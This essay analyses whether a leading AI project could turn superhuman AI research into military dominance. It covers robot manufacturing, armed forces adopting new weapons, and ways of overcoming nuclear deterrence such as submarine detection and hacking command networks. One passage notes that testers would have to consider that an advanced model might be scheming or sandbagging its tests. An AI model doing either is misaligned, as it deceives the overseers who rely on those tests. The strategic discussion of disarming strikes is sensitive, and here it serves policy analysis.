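Car factories have more than enough room to build 12 million humanoid robots a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory could make about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, while a car factory makes about 0.1 cars. The world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year, so the robots would need about 15 per cent of the space now used to make vehicles.

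Refitting an American car plant takes six to ten months. The American Spectator's *The Robot Revolution Is Nigh* reports that Tesla has said it will use the part of its Fremont factory that made the Model S and Model X to build humanoid robots, with a long-term goal of a million a year. Building a new factory takes two years or more in most Western countries but can take only six to nine months in China.

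AI 2027 compares its build-up to the conversion of industry in the Second World War, with superintelligence making everything faster. Denain and Rivière collected growth rates from that war and the war in Ukraine. The last column converts them into doubling times:

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth during | Doubling time during |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
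| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 5½ months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 times | 5½ months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1 | 1.7 times | 16 months |

A doubling every six weeks is about four times as fast as the growth of synthetic rubber production, the fastest of these examples. At synthetic rubber's growth rate, production of humanoid robots would take nearly three and a half years to rise from 64,000 a year to 12 million.

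Rapid research can also disrupt conversion. Ford started building its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941 but didn't reach one bomber an hour until 1944, partly because the Army kept changing the design. A project whose AI improved its weapons every week would have this problem all the time. It could freeze a design and accept that the weapons would be out of date when they left the factory, or use machines that switch easily between products. Lavelle recommends paying for flexible factories now by steadily ordering large numbers of cheap weapons that don't last long.

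Small drones are the best recent evidence that production can grow quickly. Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and hopes to reach 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). People doubted President Zelensky when he first promised one million. Deliveries in 2026 were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025 (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). At that rate, deliveries double about every six months, even though the country is under bombardment.

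Many of the first Ukrainian drone manufacturers were small workshops that could buy motors, cameras and batteries already used in other industries. Larger weapons are harder to make. In August 2026 Ukraine was making about 300 long-range drones a day and wanted to make 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). At 300 a day, about one in every 90 drones it made would be long-range.

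### Would the suppliers keep up?

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder criticised *Situational Awareness* for ignoring supply chains in *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (Nautilus, 2024). Making far more of an advanced product requires making far more of all its components. Robots could mine the materials for the robot factories, but somebody would have to build the mining robots first. Hossenfelder expects a robot revolution to take "decades at best".

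Denain and Rivière found that most components for humanoid robots wouldn't run out. For instance, the world makes about seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would need less than 0.1 per cent of them. The tightest constraint is precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one at each joint. If robot makers bought the entire world supply of the scarcest types, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year. Building 12 million a year would take 24 times that supply.

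Denain and Rivière find it plausible that reducer production could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027. For humanoid robots, they consider a production rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year at the end of 2030 clearly achievable, 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things go unusually well. A million a month would therefore be near the top of their range, and two years later than in AI 2027. They assume that human managers run everything and that robots don't help build robots, so a superintelligence might do better.

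Hossenfelder is therefore right about how shortages arise, but "decades" looks too long for robots. The objection is stronger for things that need a large share of the economy's output, such as electricity.

Fukuyama adds institutions to the list of obstacles. Engineers know how to give a poor city clean water, but residents don't want to pay more, workers fear for their jobs, and gangs that sell water at high prices may use violence to keep their business. AI 2027 avoids much of this by having governments waive the rules in the zones. There is a wartime precedent. The American government stopped the production of civilian cars in 1942, but that was after Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor, and a laboratory's announcement that it had a superhuman AI researcher might not persuade people to accept similar sacrifices.

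The leader in AI would not necessarily lead in production. Binder points out that if production doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the output. A two-month head start means only 12 per cent more (2^(2/12) ≈ 1.12). China made about 90 per cent of the world's humanoids in 2025, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, and can build a factory more than a year faster than most Western countries. An American company two months ahead in AI could easily be behind in robots. If production doubled every six weeks, a two-month head start would mean almost three times the output, but only for a country whose production was already growing that fast.

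### What robots could do in late 2026

Binder reports that by August 2026 robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. A factory also needs them to be reliable, because the chance of a mistake grows with each step. If a job had 20 steps and a robot succeeded at each 96 per cent of the time, it would finish the job without a mistake only 44 per cent of the time (0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44).

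Large language models can increasingly provide high-level control of robots. They run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs, and hobbyists have used them in homemade robots. This fits Binder's argument that an AI able to do any remote job will also be able to operate machinery. People have done skilled work through remote-controlled arms since the 1940s, so the machines have long been good enough for at least some tasks.

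MERICS cites an estimate that humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people. They may still be useful, since a robot that works at half speed for 24 hours does as much as one and a half people on eight-hour shifts. But most humanoids don't yet produce anything. In the first half of 2026, 69 per cent of shipments went to research and education, performances, and government centres that collect training data, down from 84 per cent in 2025, according to 凤凰网's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026).

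If the robots lack better software, a superhuman AI researcher might supply it, and every robot that could run it would improve at once. But Counterpoint's figures suggest that only about 54,000 humanoid robots went into use between January 2025 and September 2026, so there would be few to improve. AgiBot, the largest maker, told Global Times that building a prototype, designing a product for mass production and setting up supply chains are "entirely separate challenges" (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

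In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra's opponent in the debate expects that going from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion good robots will take 10 to 20 years. A leader that only wanted to make weapons could manage with far fewer robots.

### How hard is each weapon to develop?

Robot numbers say little about how long any particular weapon would take to invent. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) complains that forecasters have thought hard about how good AI could get, but that almost nobody has estimated how difficult specific technologies are. It proposes a procedure:

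1. Choose a technology and define it precisely.
2. State assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

For a weapon, the first step might be to specify a $1,000 drone that can find a tank without a radio link. The second might be to assume 100,000 AI engineers as good as the best human ones. The third would be to count the prototypes, test flights and components needed.

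One of the three objections Epoch AI answers is that people have already done this work. Economists have estimated AI's effect on growth, and others have designed distant technologies such as interstellar probes, but these studies mostly leave out explicit assumptions about AI. Epoch AI could think of only one public exception, Binder's design for a simple solar power system that robots could build and that could double in size within weeks.

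Another objection is that the future is too uncertain. Epoch AI replies that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space, and that Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples, and these examples show only that people can foresee what is possible. It defends its method partly by arguing that finding a plausible path to a technology is easier than predicting when the technology will exist, but the date is what matters to a leader with a few months' head start.

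The last objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Epoch AI suggests first considering what a billion AIs that only match top human experts could do. If they could develop the technology within a few years, smarter ones could too. This test can't rule a weapon out, because something smarter might build one that a billion human-level experts couldn't build in time. A negative result would still show which abilities sceptics and believers disagree about.

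### Weapons that need little mass

A leader might avoid having to mass-produce weapons by choosing one needed only in small quantities, such as a biological weapon. Small drones partly qualify, because a million drones weighing two kilograms each would total 2,000 tonnes, which one cargo ship could carry.

A light weapon can still take a lot of industry to make. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, and the United States had to build a huge plant at Hanford to produce that plutonium. A leader who needs a weapon quickly needs one whose materials and machines already exist, as they did for Ukraine's first drones.

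Apart from hacking, the fastest way to turn research into military power is probably to write new software for existing equipment. An army could improve the guidance of thousands of missiles it already has, and a navy might find submarines more easily by analysing the signals from its present sensors in a new way. Both upgrades would still need tests, but crews would already know the equipment. A company would gain little from this approach because it has no missiles or sonar to improve.

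## Would armed forces adopt what the project invents?

New software for old missiles is useless until officers are willing to rely on it. Armed forces often take years to learn to use an invention well, and the country that invented it may not gain the most from it. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully. Senior officers resisted radio because it let people on land give orders to captains at sea.

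### Money and reorganisation

Adoption capacity is an armed force's ability to pay for a new technology and to reorganise itself to use it well. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that a country needs both. If an innovation is expensive but fits easily into existing forces, the rich established powers gain. If it is cheap but disruptive, newcomers, which have less to disrupt, can overtake them. If it is both expensive and disruptive, few countries adopt it successfully, and the first to do so keeps its advantage for a long time.

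Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, notes that the Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was the world's best navy at using battleships, and at first it wanted carriers mainly to launch spotter aircraft for them. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, learned to use carriers as mobile airfields that could attack on their own.

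This took a great deal of reorganisation. In the 1920s Captain Joseph Reeves drilled the crew of the first American carrier, the Langley, until it could operate about 40 aircraft instead of about 14. A law of 1926 reserved the command of carriers for aviators, so an ambitious officer could become a pilot without harming his career. In Britain, the RAF controlled the navy's aircraft until the late 1930s, and few admirals had ever flown. The British understood what carriers could do. In November 1940, 21 aircraft from a single carrier put three Italian battleships out of action at Taranto. But a year later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor with about 350 aircraft from six carriers, an attack the Royal Navy could not have matched.

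Knowing how carriers worked wasn't enough for latecomers either. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. By 2018 China had been working on it for two decades and, in Horowitz's judgement, was only starting to become competent.

AI could be cheap for armed forces to adopt but disruptive. Training a model is expensive, but an army can copy the finished software at little cost. Some uses fit easily into existing forces. Software that analyses drone video, for example, helps the analysts who already do that job and doesn't threaten anybody's status. But a swarm of drones that replaces crewed fighters threatens the pilots who run most air forces. Horowitz blames resistance to this kind of threat for the American military's failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from a carrier and land on it by itself.

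If this is right, the country with the best AI may not have the armed forces best able to use it. But the theory is easier to apply in hindsight. As Horowitz says of arguments about military culture, it can be hard to tell whether an organisation is able to adopt something until it has tried.

### Spreading a technology widely

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, has uses almost everywhere and keeps improving. Ding argues that countries rise more by spreading such technologies through many industries than by inventing them. Around 1900, for example, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy by training large numbers of ordinary engineers and putting better machinery in all kinds of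 factories.

Ding and Dafoe had already applied this idea to armed forces, using electricity as their main case. Electricity changed war through searchlights, gun-firing systems, telephones, radios and eventually radar, and by powering the factories that made other equipment. These changes took decades. Factories first used dynamos in the 1870s, but even the British navy had only a patchy global radio network in 1914, and radar became important in the Second World War.

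Ding and Dafoe also found that a strong civilian industry mattered a great deal. Before the First World War, the Russian army sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and too few skilled workers. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had 25 telephones. The Germans listened to Russian marching orders over the radio and took 100,000 prisoners. Russia's submarines were much closer to Britain's, which suggests that general backwardness doesn't explain the whole gap in electrification. A small group of specialists can build good submarines, but electrifying a whole military requires skilled workers throughout it.

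Applied to AI, the theory suggests that an army needs many competent AI engineers more than it needs star researchers or the most advanced model. Ding and Dafoe date the start of the present wave of AI to the early 2010s. If AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects could take until around the 2050s to appear.

That date deserves little weight. It comes from one historical case, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that adoption may be getting faster in general. Armies had to install generators and wiring before they could use electricity, whereas they already have computers. Building a single decisive weapon would also be more like building submarines than electrifying an army. Navies adopted submarines more quickly, but not quickly enough to keep rivals out. The US Navy acquired its first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine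 fleets.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually through civilian life too. Their essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), distinguishes four processes:

- **Invention:** researchers develop new AI methods, such as large language models.
- **Innovation:** companies turn the methods into products.
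- **Adoption:** a person, team or firm decides to use a product.
- **Diffusion:** use spreads through society, which may require changes to organisations, laws and customs.

An intelligence explosion would speed up invention directly, but the other three depend on people outside the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think diffusion is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. One tool for detecting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could expand road tests only as far as safety allowed.

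Weapons should be a harder case still, since an army can't rehearse a real war and the enemy will try to fool its software.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, responds in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. Hospitals may still lack a good sepsis detector, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without involving their hospital. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. The *AI 2027* scenario also depends on adoption only by the AI companies, the government and the military.

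Both sides have good evidence, but it concerns different kinds of use. A doctor can ask a chatbot for a second opinion without anyone's permission, and the doctor still makes the decision. A staff officer can use one to draft a report in much the same way. But nobody can connect a chatbot to a missile battery without permission, and most routes from AI research to military dominance depend on uses closer to that.

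In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from November 2025, the two sides nevertheless agree that AI may still be too unreliable in 2029 for settings that demand very high assurance. They also agree that current AI shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their view would fail if, within a decade, somebody developed and deployed "strong AGI", meaning AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as the best humans. They doubt that anyone can build such a system in a laboratory, because they think it would have to learn from use in the real world.

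AI has advanced quickly since that forecast, so 2029 may be too pessimistic. But an AI could qualify as a superhuman researcher without anyone knowing how reliable it is in combat.

### What American forces have adopted

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap autonomous drones and boats within 18 to 24 months. By August 2025 the forces had received hundreds. Some of the chosen systems were unreliable or too expensive to buy in quantity, and the Pentagon had trouble finding software that could control large numbers of drones from different makers. It gave the work to a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

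Software for analysts did better, though adoption took years. Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to identify objects in drone video automatically. It grew into a system that combines data from many sensors and helps staff choose targets, and by May 2025 it had more than 20,000 users.

Chatbots spread much faster than Maven. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial models. By early February, two months later, more than a million of about three million eligible people had used it. Maven took eight years to reach a fiftieth as many. However, the GenAI.mil figure counts anyone who tried the site, and most military office work is far removed from combat.

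In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memorandum calling for an "AI-first" force. It told the department to make the latest models available within 30 days of their public release and set up a board to remove bureaucratic obstacles. The 30-day target would not cover a model that its developer never released. Funding has lagged behind this policy. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the military analyst Paul Scharre estimated that AI receives roughly 1 per cent of the American defence budget, and described the rivalry with China as an "adoption competition" rather than an arms race.

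American forces have used AI in combat operations this year. In March the head of Central Command, which was running the campaign against Iran, confirmed that his staff used AI tools to sift large amounts of data in seconds, but said humans still decided what to shoot. American newspapers reported that Anthropic's Claude had also helped in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. This shows that a large language model can be useful in war within a few years of its invention, though it's hard to tell how much difference the AI made because the United States was already far stronger than either opponent.

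The Pentagon's slow progress with OpenBrain's AI in AI 2027 therefore looks realistic. However, the real Pentagon signed contracts with AI companies more than a year earlier than in the scenario. In the summer of 2025, it signed contracts worth up to $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

### A new command for drones

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. It would be the 12th combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. A memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026) describes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives the timetable:

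| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and tell the services to create careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Discuss the command's powers over purchasing and personnel with Congress |
| 7 January 2027 | Propose a commander to the President |
| 1 October 2027 | Begin operating |

The tasks in the timetable resemble the organisational burdens in Horowitz's theory, and none involves inventing a better drone. The command also needs Congress to pass a law, although according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate some existing powers if Congress didn't act. The services are reorganising as well. The Army is setting up its own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, as Scanlon (2026) reports in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*.

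A year is fast for the Pentagon, but it is several times as long as any AI company's current lead, and the command will only have started work by then.

Hegseth named the project after the Battle of Agincourt, where English archers with longbows defeated a larger French army in 1415. Vincent notes that France went on to win the war. The longbow wasn't new, since the English had used it to win at Crécy nearly 70 years earlier. The French could easily have copied the bow, but a good archer needed years of practice, which English kings had made compulsory.

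### China

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have made "intelligentised" warfare an official goal. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counted nearly 3,000 AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. Chinese arms makers have advertised vehicles that use models from the AI company DeepSeek, and Chinese researchers have published work on using AI to plan battles and control drone swarms.

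Contracts and advertisements show what the PLA wants but are weak evidence of what its units can do. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so its officers haven't been able to learn which of these systems work in combat. Chinese military writers worry about poor data, unreliable networks and software that commanders can't explain.

China's political system could speed or slow its adoption of military AI. Horowitz suggests that autocracies may find military AI attractive because they don't fully trust their own people. But the Chinese Communist Party, which has repeatedly purged its generals, may be just as reluctant to trust a machine it doesn't understand. China also has a large civilian AI industry and makes most of the world's humanoid robots. According to Ding and Dafoe's theory, these strengths should help it adopt AI widely even if an American company has the best model.

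### Would a war speed things up?

One reply to the sceptics, published in Lawfare, is that hospitals and companies have good reasons to be cautious, but in war even a small advantage can be worth having, and commanders fear that the enemy will get it first.

The First World War, several acts of Congress and presidential orders helped force the US Navy to take radio seriously. Iran's Shahed attack drones worked so well for Russia in Ukraine that the United States copied them. The Pentagon displayed its version, LUCAS, in July 2025, and American forces fired it at Iran in February 2026. A military can therefore adopt a rival's invention within months when it is cheap, simple and already proven by someone else, but the first weapon invented by the leader's superhuman AI would presumably be unproven.

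An AI project that hoped to win before its rivals reacted would also have to get its weapons adopted in peacetime, or start a war to speed up adoption. Even in wartime, a legislature has to fund the weapon, commanders have to approve how it is used, and crews have to learn when to trust it.

That last task is harder than it sounds. In an interview for the Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), Horowitz describes automation bias, which means trusting an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 targets and is right about 80 per cent of them. Officers who treat it as 95 per cent accurate will expect 50 mistakes when there are 200. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries mistook a British and an American aircraft for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

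Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people who know nothing about AI tend to distrust it too much, people who know a little are the most likely to trust it too much, and those who know more judge it better. If a force adopted a new AI within weeks, many of its people would know only a little about it and might trust it too much.

### Could the AI do the work of integration?

A superhuman AI could do much of the work that makes adoption slow. It could connect old radios to new software, write manuals, tutor every soldier individually, run realistic exercises and fill in procurement forms. The AI Futures Project adds that a superintelligence could persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. Dynamos couldn't help anyone install them, so this help is the strongest reason to think that the spread of electricity is a poor guide to how quickly armed forces would adopt new inventions.

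But the time saved may not be enough for a leader with a short lead. If AI had made the US Navy's adoption of radio ten times faster, it would still have taken 18 months. AI might not have sped it up that much, because the officers who resisted radio already understood what it would do. They objected to losing their independence, and better manuals wouldn't have changed their minds. A very persuasive AI might have, but only if someone had allowed it to lobby the admirals.

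People would also have to decide whether the AI's work was safe to use. Erin Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, points out that AGI would be information technology, which has no military effect until somebody integrates it with hardware or infrastructure. Testers would have to consider that an advanced model might be scheming against them or deliberately doing badly on their tests. An army could ask the AI to check its own work, but that would do little to reassure commanders who distrusted it. Independent testers would need time, and probably their own AI that was nearly as capable.

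Armed forces would most quickly adopt inventions that don't change ranks, careers or who makes the final decision, such as better tools for analysis (as with Project Maven) and better software for existing sensors.

### Could the project field its own weapons?

A project might avoid the armed services by hiring engineers, building drones and operating them itself, as a contractor or as a new branch of government. It would have no senior officers attached to older weapons, and Horowitz argues that younger organisations adopt new technologies more easily.

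Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is a partial precedent. Within weeks of Russia's invasion in 2022, it was carrying much of the Ukrainian army's communications while SpaceX ran the satellites. That September, Elon Musk refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. So a private company can provide an important military service quickly and can also refuse it. But Starlink was already a commercial product, and Ukraine's soldiers did the fighting.

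A project with its own weapons would need explosives licences, test sites and permission to use airspace and radio frequencies, and it could hardly hide all of this from the government. It would also need people to maintain, guard and transport the weapons. Robots might eventually replace those people, along with the soldiers who might refuse an order, but until then the project would have to recruit and train a small armed force.

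The Autonomous Warfare Command is a milder version of the same idea. Defense Secretary Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities" so that it doesn't have to wait for the Army, Navy and Air Force to buy drones. Even with his full support, it still needs action from Congress, a commander and a year to set up. A private project wouldn't have that support unless the government decided to back it.

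## Could the leader overcome nuclear deterrence?

A leader that built and deployed its new weapons would still face rivals with nuclear weapons. Russia and China both have second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. As long as a rival keeps that ability, the leader can't invade without risking its own cities, however good its drones are.

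The political scientist James Fearon explains why nuclear deterrence is such a hard test of dominance in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Before nuclear weapons, a country usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could devastate the enemy's cities, so the larger and richer side had a big advantage. Nuclear missiles can destroy the cities without the army being defeated first. The United States can't safely invade nuclear-armed North Korea, even though North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy.

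Fearon compares an intense conflict between major powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak state that cares enough about the outcome can outbid a strong one. Kim Jong Un, for example, plausibly cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

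If so, an AI that made its owner ten times richer would give that owner little extra power over a nuclear state. The AI would have to take away the state's ability to retaliate. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about this for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, described three ways to do so in an interview with 80,000 Hours. An attacker could destroy the weapons, cut their links to the people who control them, or shoot down the missiles after launch. A real attempt would probably combine all three.

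### Finding submarines

Nuclear weapons are hardest to find when they are on submarines. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Only low-frequency sound travels far under water, and the ocean distorts it on the way. A modern missile submarine is also very quiet compared with waves and merchant ships. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had heard the other.

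AI could help a navy find submarines by combining many faint signals. A steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar might detect the wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Underwater drones could listen in places ships rarely visit. But Winter-Levy points out that a navy would need enormous numbers of drones, which have limited endurance and can't easily communicate in secret. A rival could sabotage sensors near its coast, jam them, or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

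Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* examines quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics for detecting submarines. Only the use of AI to process sounds that navies already collect offered a real, though incremental, improvement. Sanchez concludes that, at least in the near term, none of these technologies meaningfully threatens submarines that are now hard to find.

Submarines have been easier to find in the past. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet navy was slow to adapt. A country can therefore lose much of the protection it expects from hiding nuclear weapons at sea for years, although the Americans never got close to being able to destroy every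 Soviet weapon.

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) consider a much larger change in *AI and International Security*. They suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster, so that by 2040 the field has made a century of progress at the earlier pace. Before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment, the science of finding it would be 50 years beyond the level expected at the end of its service.

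The factor of ten is an assumption that Pruet and colleagues use to illustrate the problem, not a forecast. New sensors need trials at sea, and faster research would also help engineers build quieter submarines and better decoys. But a submarine stays in service for decades, while a navy could install better sonar-analysis software across its fleet in a few weeks, although even perfect software can't recover a sound that no sensor picked up.

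### The odds of destroying all ten

Suppose that a rival has ten missile submarines at sea and that an attack destroys each with probability p. If the results are independent of one another:

chance of destroying all ten = p¹⁰

If the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each target, it destroys all ten only about 60 per cent of the time. With a 99 per cent chance per target, it destroys all ten about 90 per cent of the time. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying all ten, it would need a 99.9 per cent chance per target.

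A single surviving submarine can do terrible damage. A Russian Borei-class submarine has 16 missiles with up to six warheads each, for a maximum of 96. Winter-Levy says some submarines could carry as many as 200 warheads, though outside estimates put the usual American load at about 90. China's present submarines each have 12 missiles, so even with only one warhead per missile, one submarine could hit 12 cities.

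The results probably wouldn't be independent, because the attacker might find all ten submarines by the same method. In the extreme case, the method has a 95 per cent chance of finding every submarine and a 5 per cent chance of finding none. Each submarine is still 95 per cent likely to be lost, but the chance of destroying all ten rises from 60 to 95 per cent. If the attack fails, however, all ten survive instead of one or two. A clever decoy or a software mistake could cause such a failure. Dependence could also hurt the attacker if the first explosion warned the other nine crews, making their submarines harder to hit.

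Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, makes a detailed technical case that AI could make a disarming attack possible, and thinks it would work best as a surprise in peacetime. Most missile submarines are then in port, bombers are at their airfields and mobile launchers are in their garrisons, so an attacker would only have to search for a handful of submarines at sea. If there were two, a 0.95 chance of destroying each would give a 90 per cent chance of destroying both. Having two submarines at sea instead of ten would help the attacker about as much as raising the chance against each of the ten from 0.95 to 0.99. A rival that feared an attack could reverse most of this gain by sending more submarines to sea.

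### Following missiles on trucks

Russia and China also carry long-range missiles on large trucks, which can hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. Satellites used to pass overhead too rarely to follow them. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, describe how quickly satellite coverage is improving. Around 1990, a French imaging satellite cost $200 million to build, and two of them could photograph a given place once a day. A fleet of 21 newer satellites, costing less than $5 million each, can do so six times a day in much finer detail, and its operator plans to increase this to as many as 30 times a day. AI can search the pictures far faster than human analysts can.

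But a truck can leave before a missile arrives. If it drives at 30 miles an hour for 20 minutes, it could be anywhere within ten miles of where the satellite saw it, an area of about 314 square miles. At 60 miles an hour the area is four times as large. Roads and hills would rule out much of that area, but a rival could still make an attack much harder by driving faster.

MacDonald's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* modelled a search that combined several kinds of sensor, including radar satellites. Simple changes in how crews operated were enough to keep the missiles safe, and technical countermeasures could protect them into the near future. Decoys also help, because an attacker facing 100 launchers and 900 convincing fakes would need to tell them apart or hit 1,000 targets at once.

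AI could help design the fakes as well as detect them. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the RAND researcher Edward Geist expects AI to improve military deception and act as a "fog of war machine". The hiding side has the easier job because it only has to leave the attacker unsure.

### Cutting off the order to retaliate

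An attacker might try to stop anyone from ordering a nuclear launch before going after the weapons themselves. America's nuclear command network has more than 150 systems, including radars, satellites, aircraft and bunkers. Winter-Levy considers AI-assisted hacking the most plausible threat to such a network and the hardest to assess. Delaying a launch order by even a few hours could help an attacker that was still searching for submarines and missile trucks.

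Governments can keep the most important parts of these networks off the internet and maintain several separate ways to send an order. Fearon also suggests giving the sender and receiver printed tables of random codes. If they use each code only once and keep the tables secret, no advance in mathematics can break their messages. The cryptography in which Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses lacks this guarantee. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit, so finding them would help the attacker little.

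Some countries have also prepared to retaliate without a live order. A British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate if its leaders were dead. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites two American writers, Lowther and McGiffin, who suggested in 2019 that the United States might need an automated, AI-based response system. Such a system would make it less tempting to attack the leadership, but a false alarm could be catastrophic.

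### Intercepting what survives

The attack Pimpale describes depends on missile defence, because an attacker with a good enough defence doesn't have to destroy every weapon on the ground. A long-range missile travels between continents in about half an hour, at up to 20 times the speed of sound. Above the atmosphere, light decoys follow the same path as the real warheads. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each warhead, it could target 11 warheads and would have about a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all.

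Suppose instead that one Russian submarine escaped and fired all 96 of its warheads:

| Share of warheads the defence stops, on average | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 4.8 | under 1 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 1 | 38 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 0.1 | 91 per cent |

Aschenbrenner is much more hopeful about missile defence. Situational Awareness cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies intercepted "99%" of about 300 missiles and drones. But more than half were slow drones, and all carried ordinary explosives. At the same interception rate, ten out of 1,000 nuclear warheads would get through.

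He also expects robot factories to produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, which depends on industrial growth that hasn't begun. Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which a superpower could afford if AI made each one far cheaper. A defender needs so many because most are over the wrong part of the world at any given moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that it would take more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy a single North Korean missile soon after launch.

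Rivals would see these interceptors being deployed and could build more missiles, or weapons that avoid the defence. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean. Fearon thinks a country facing a near-perfect missile defence might try to smuggle in bombs.

### How large a lead would be enough?

Aschenbrenner thinks a couple of years would be enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. Besides better sensors and interceptors, he imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that enter enemy territory undetected to find and sabotage nuclear forces. He doesn't explain how the drones would get there, power themselves, or reach a submarine at sea.

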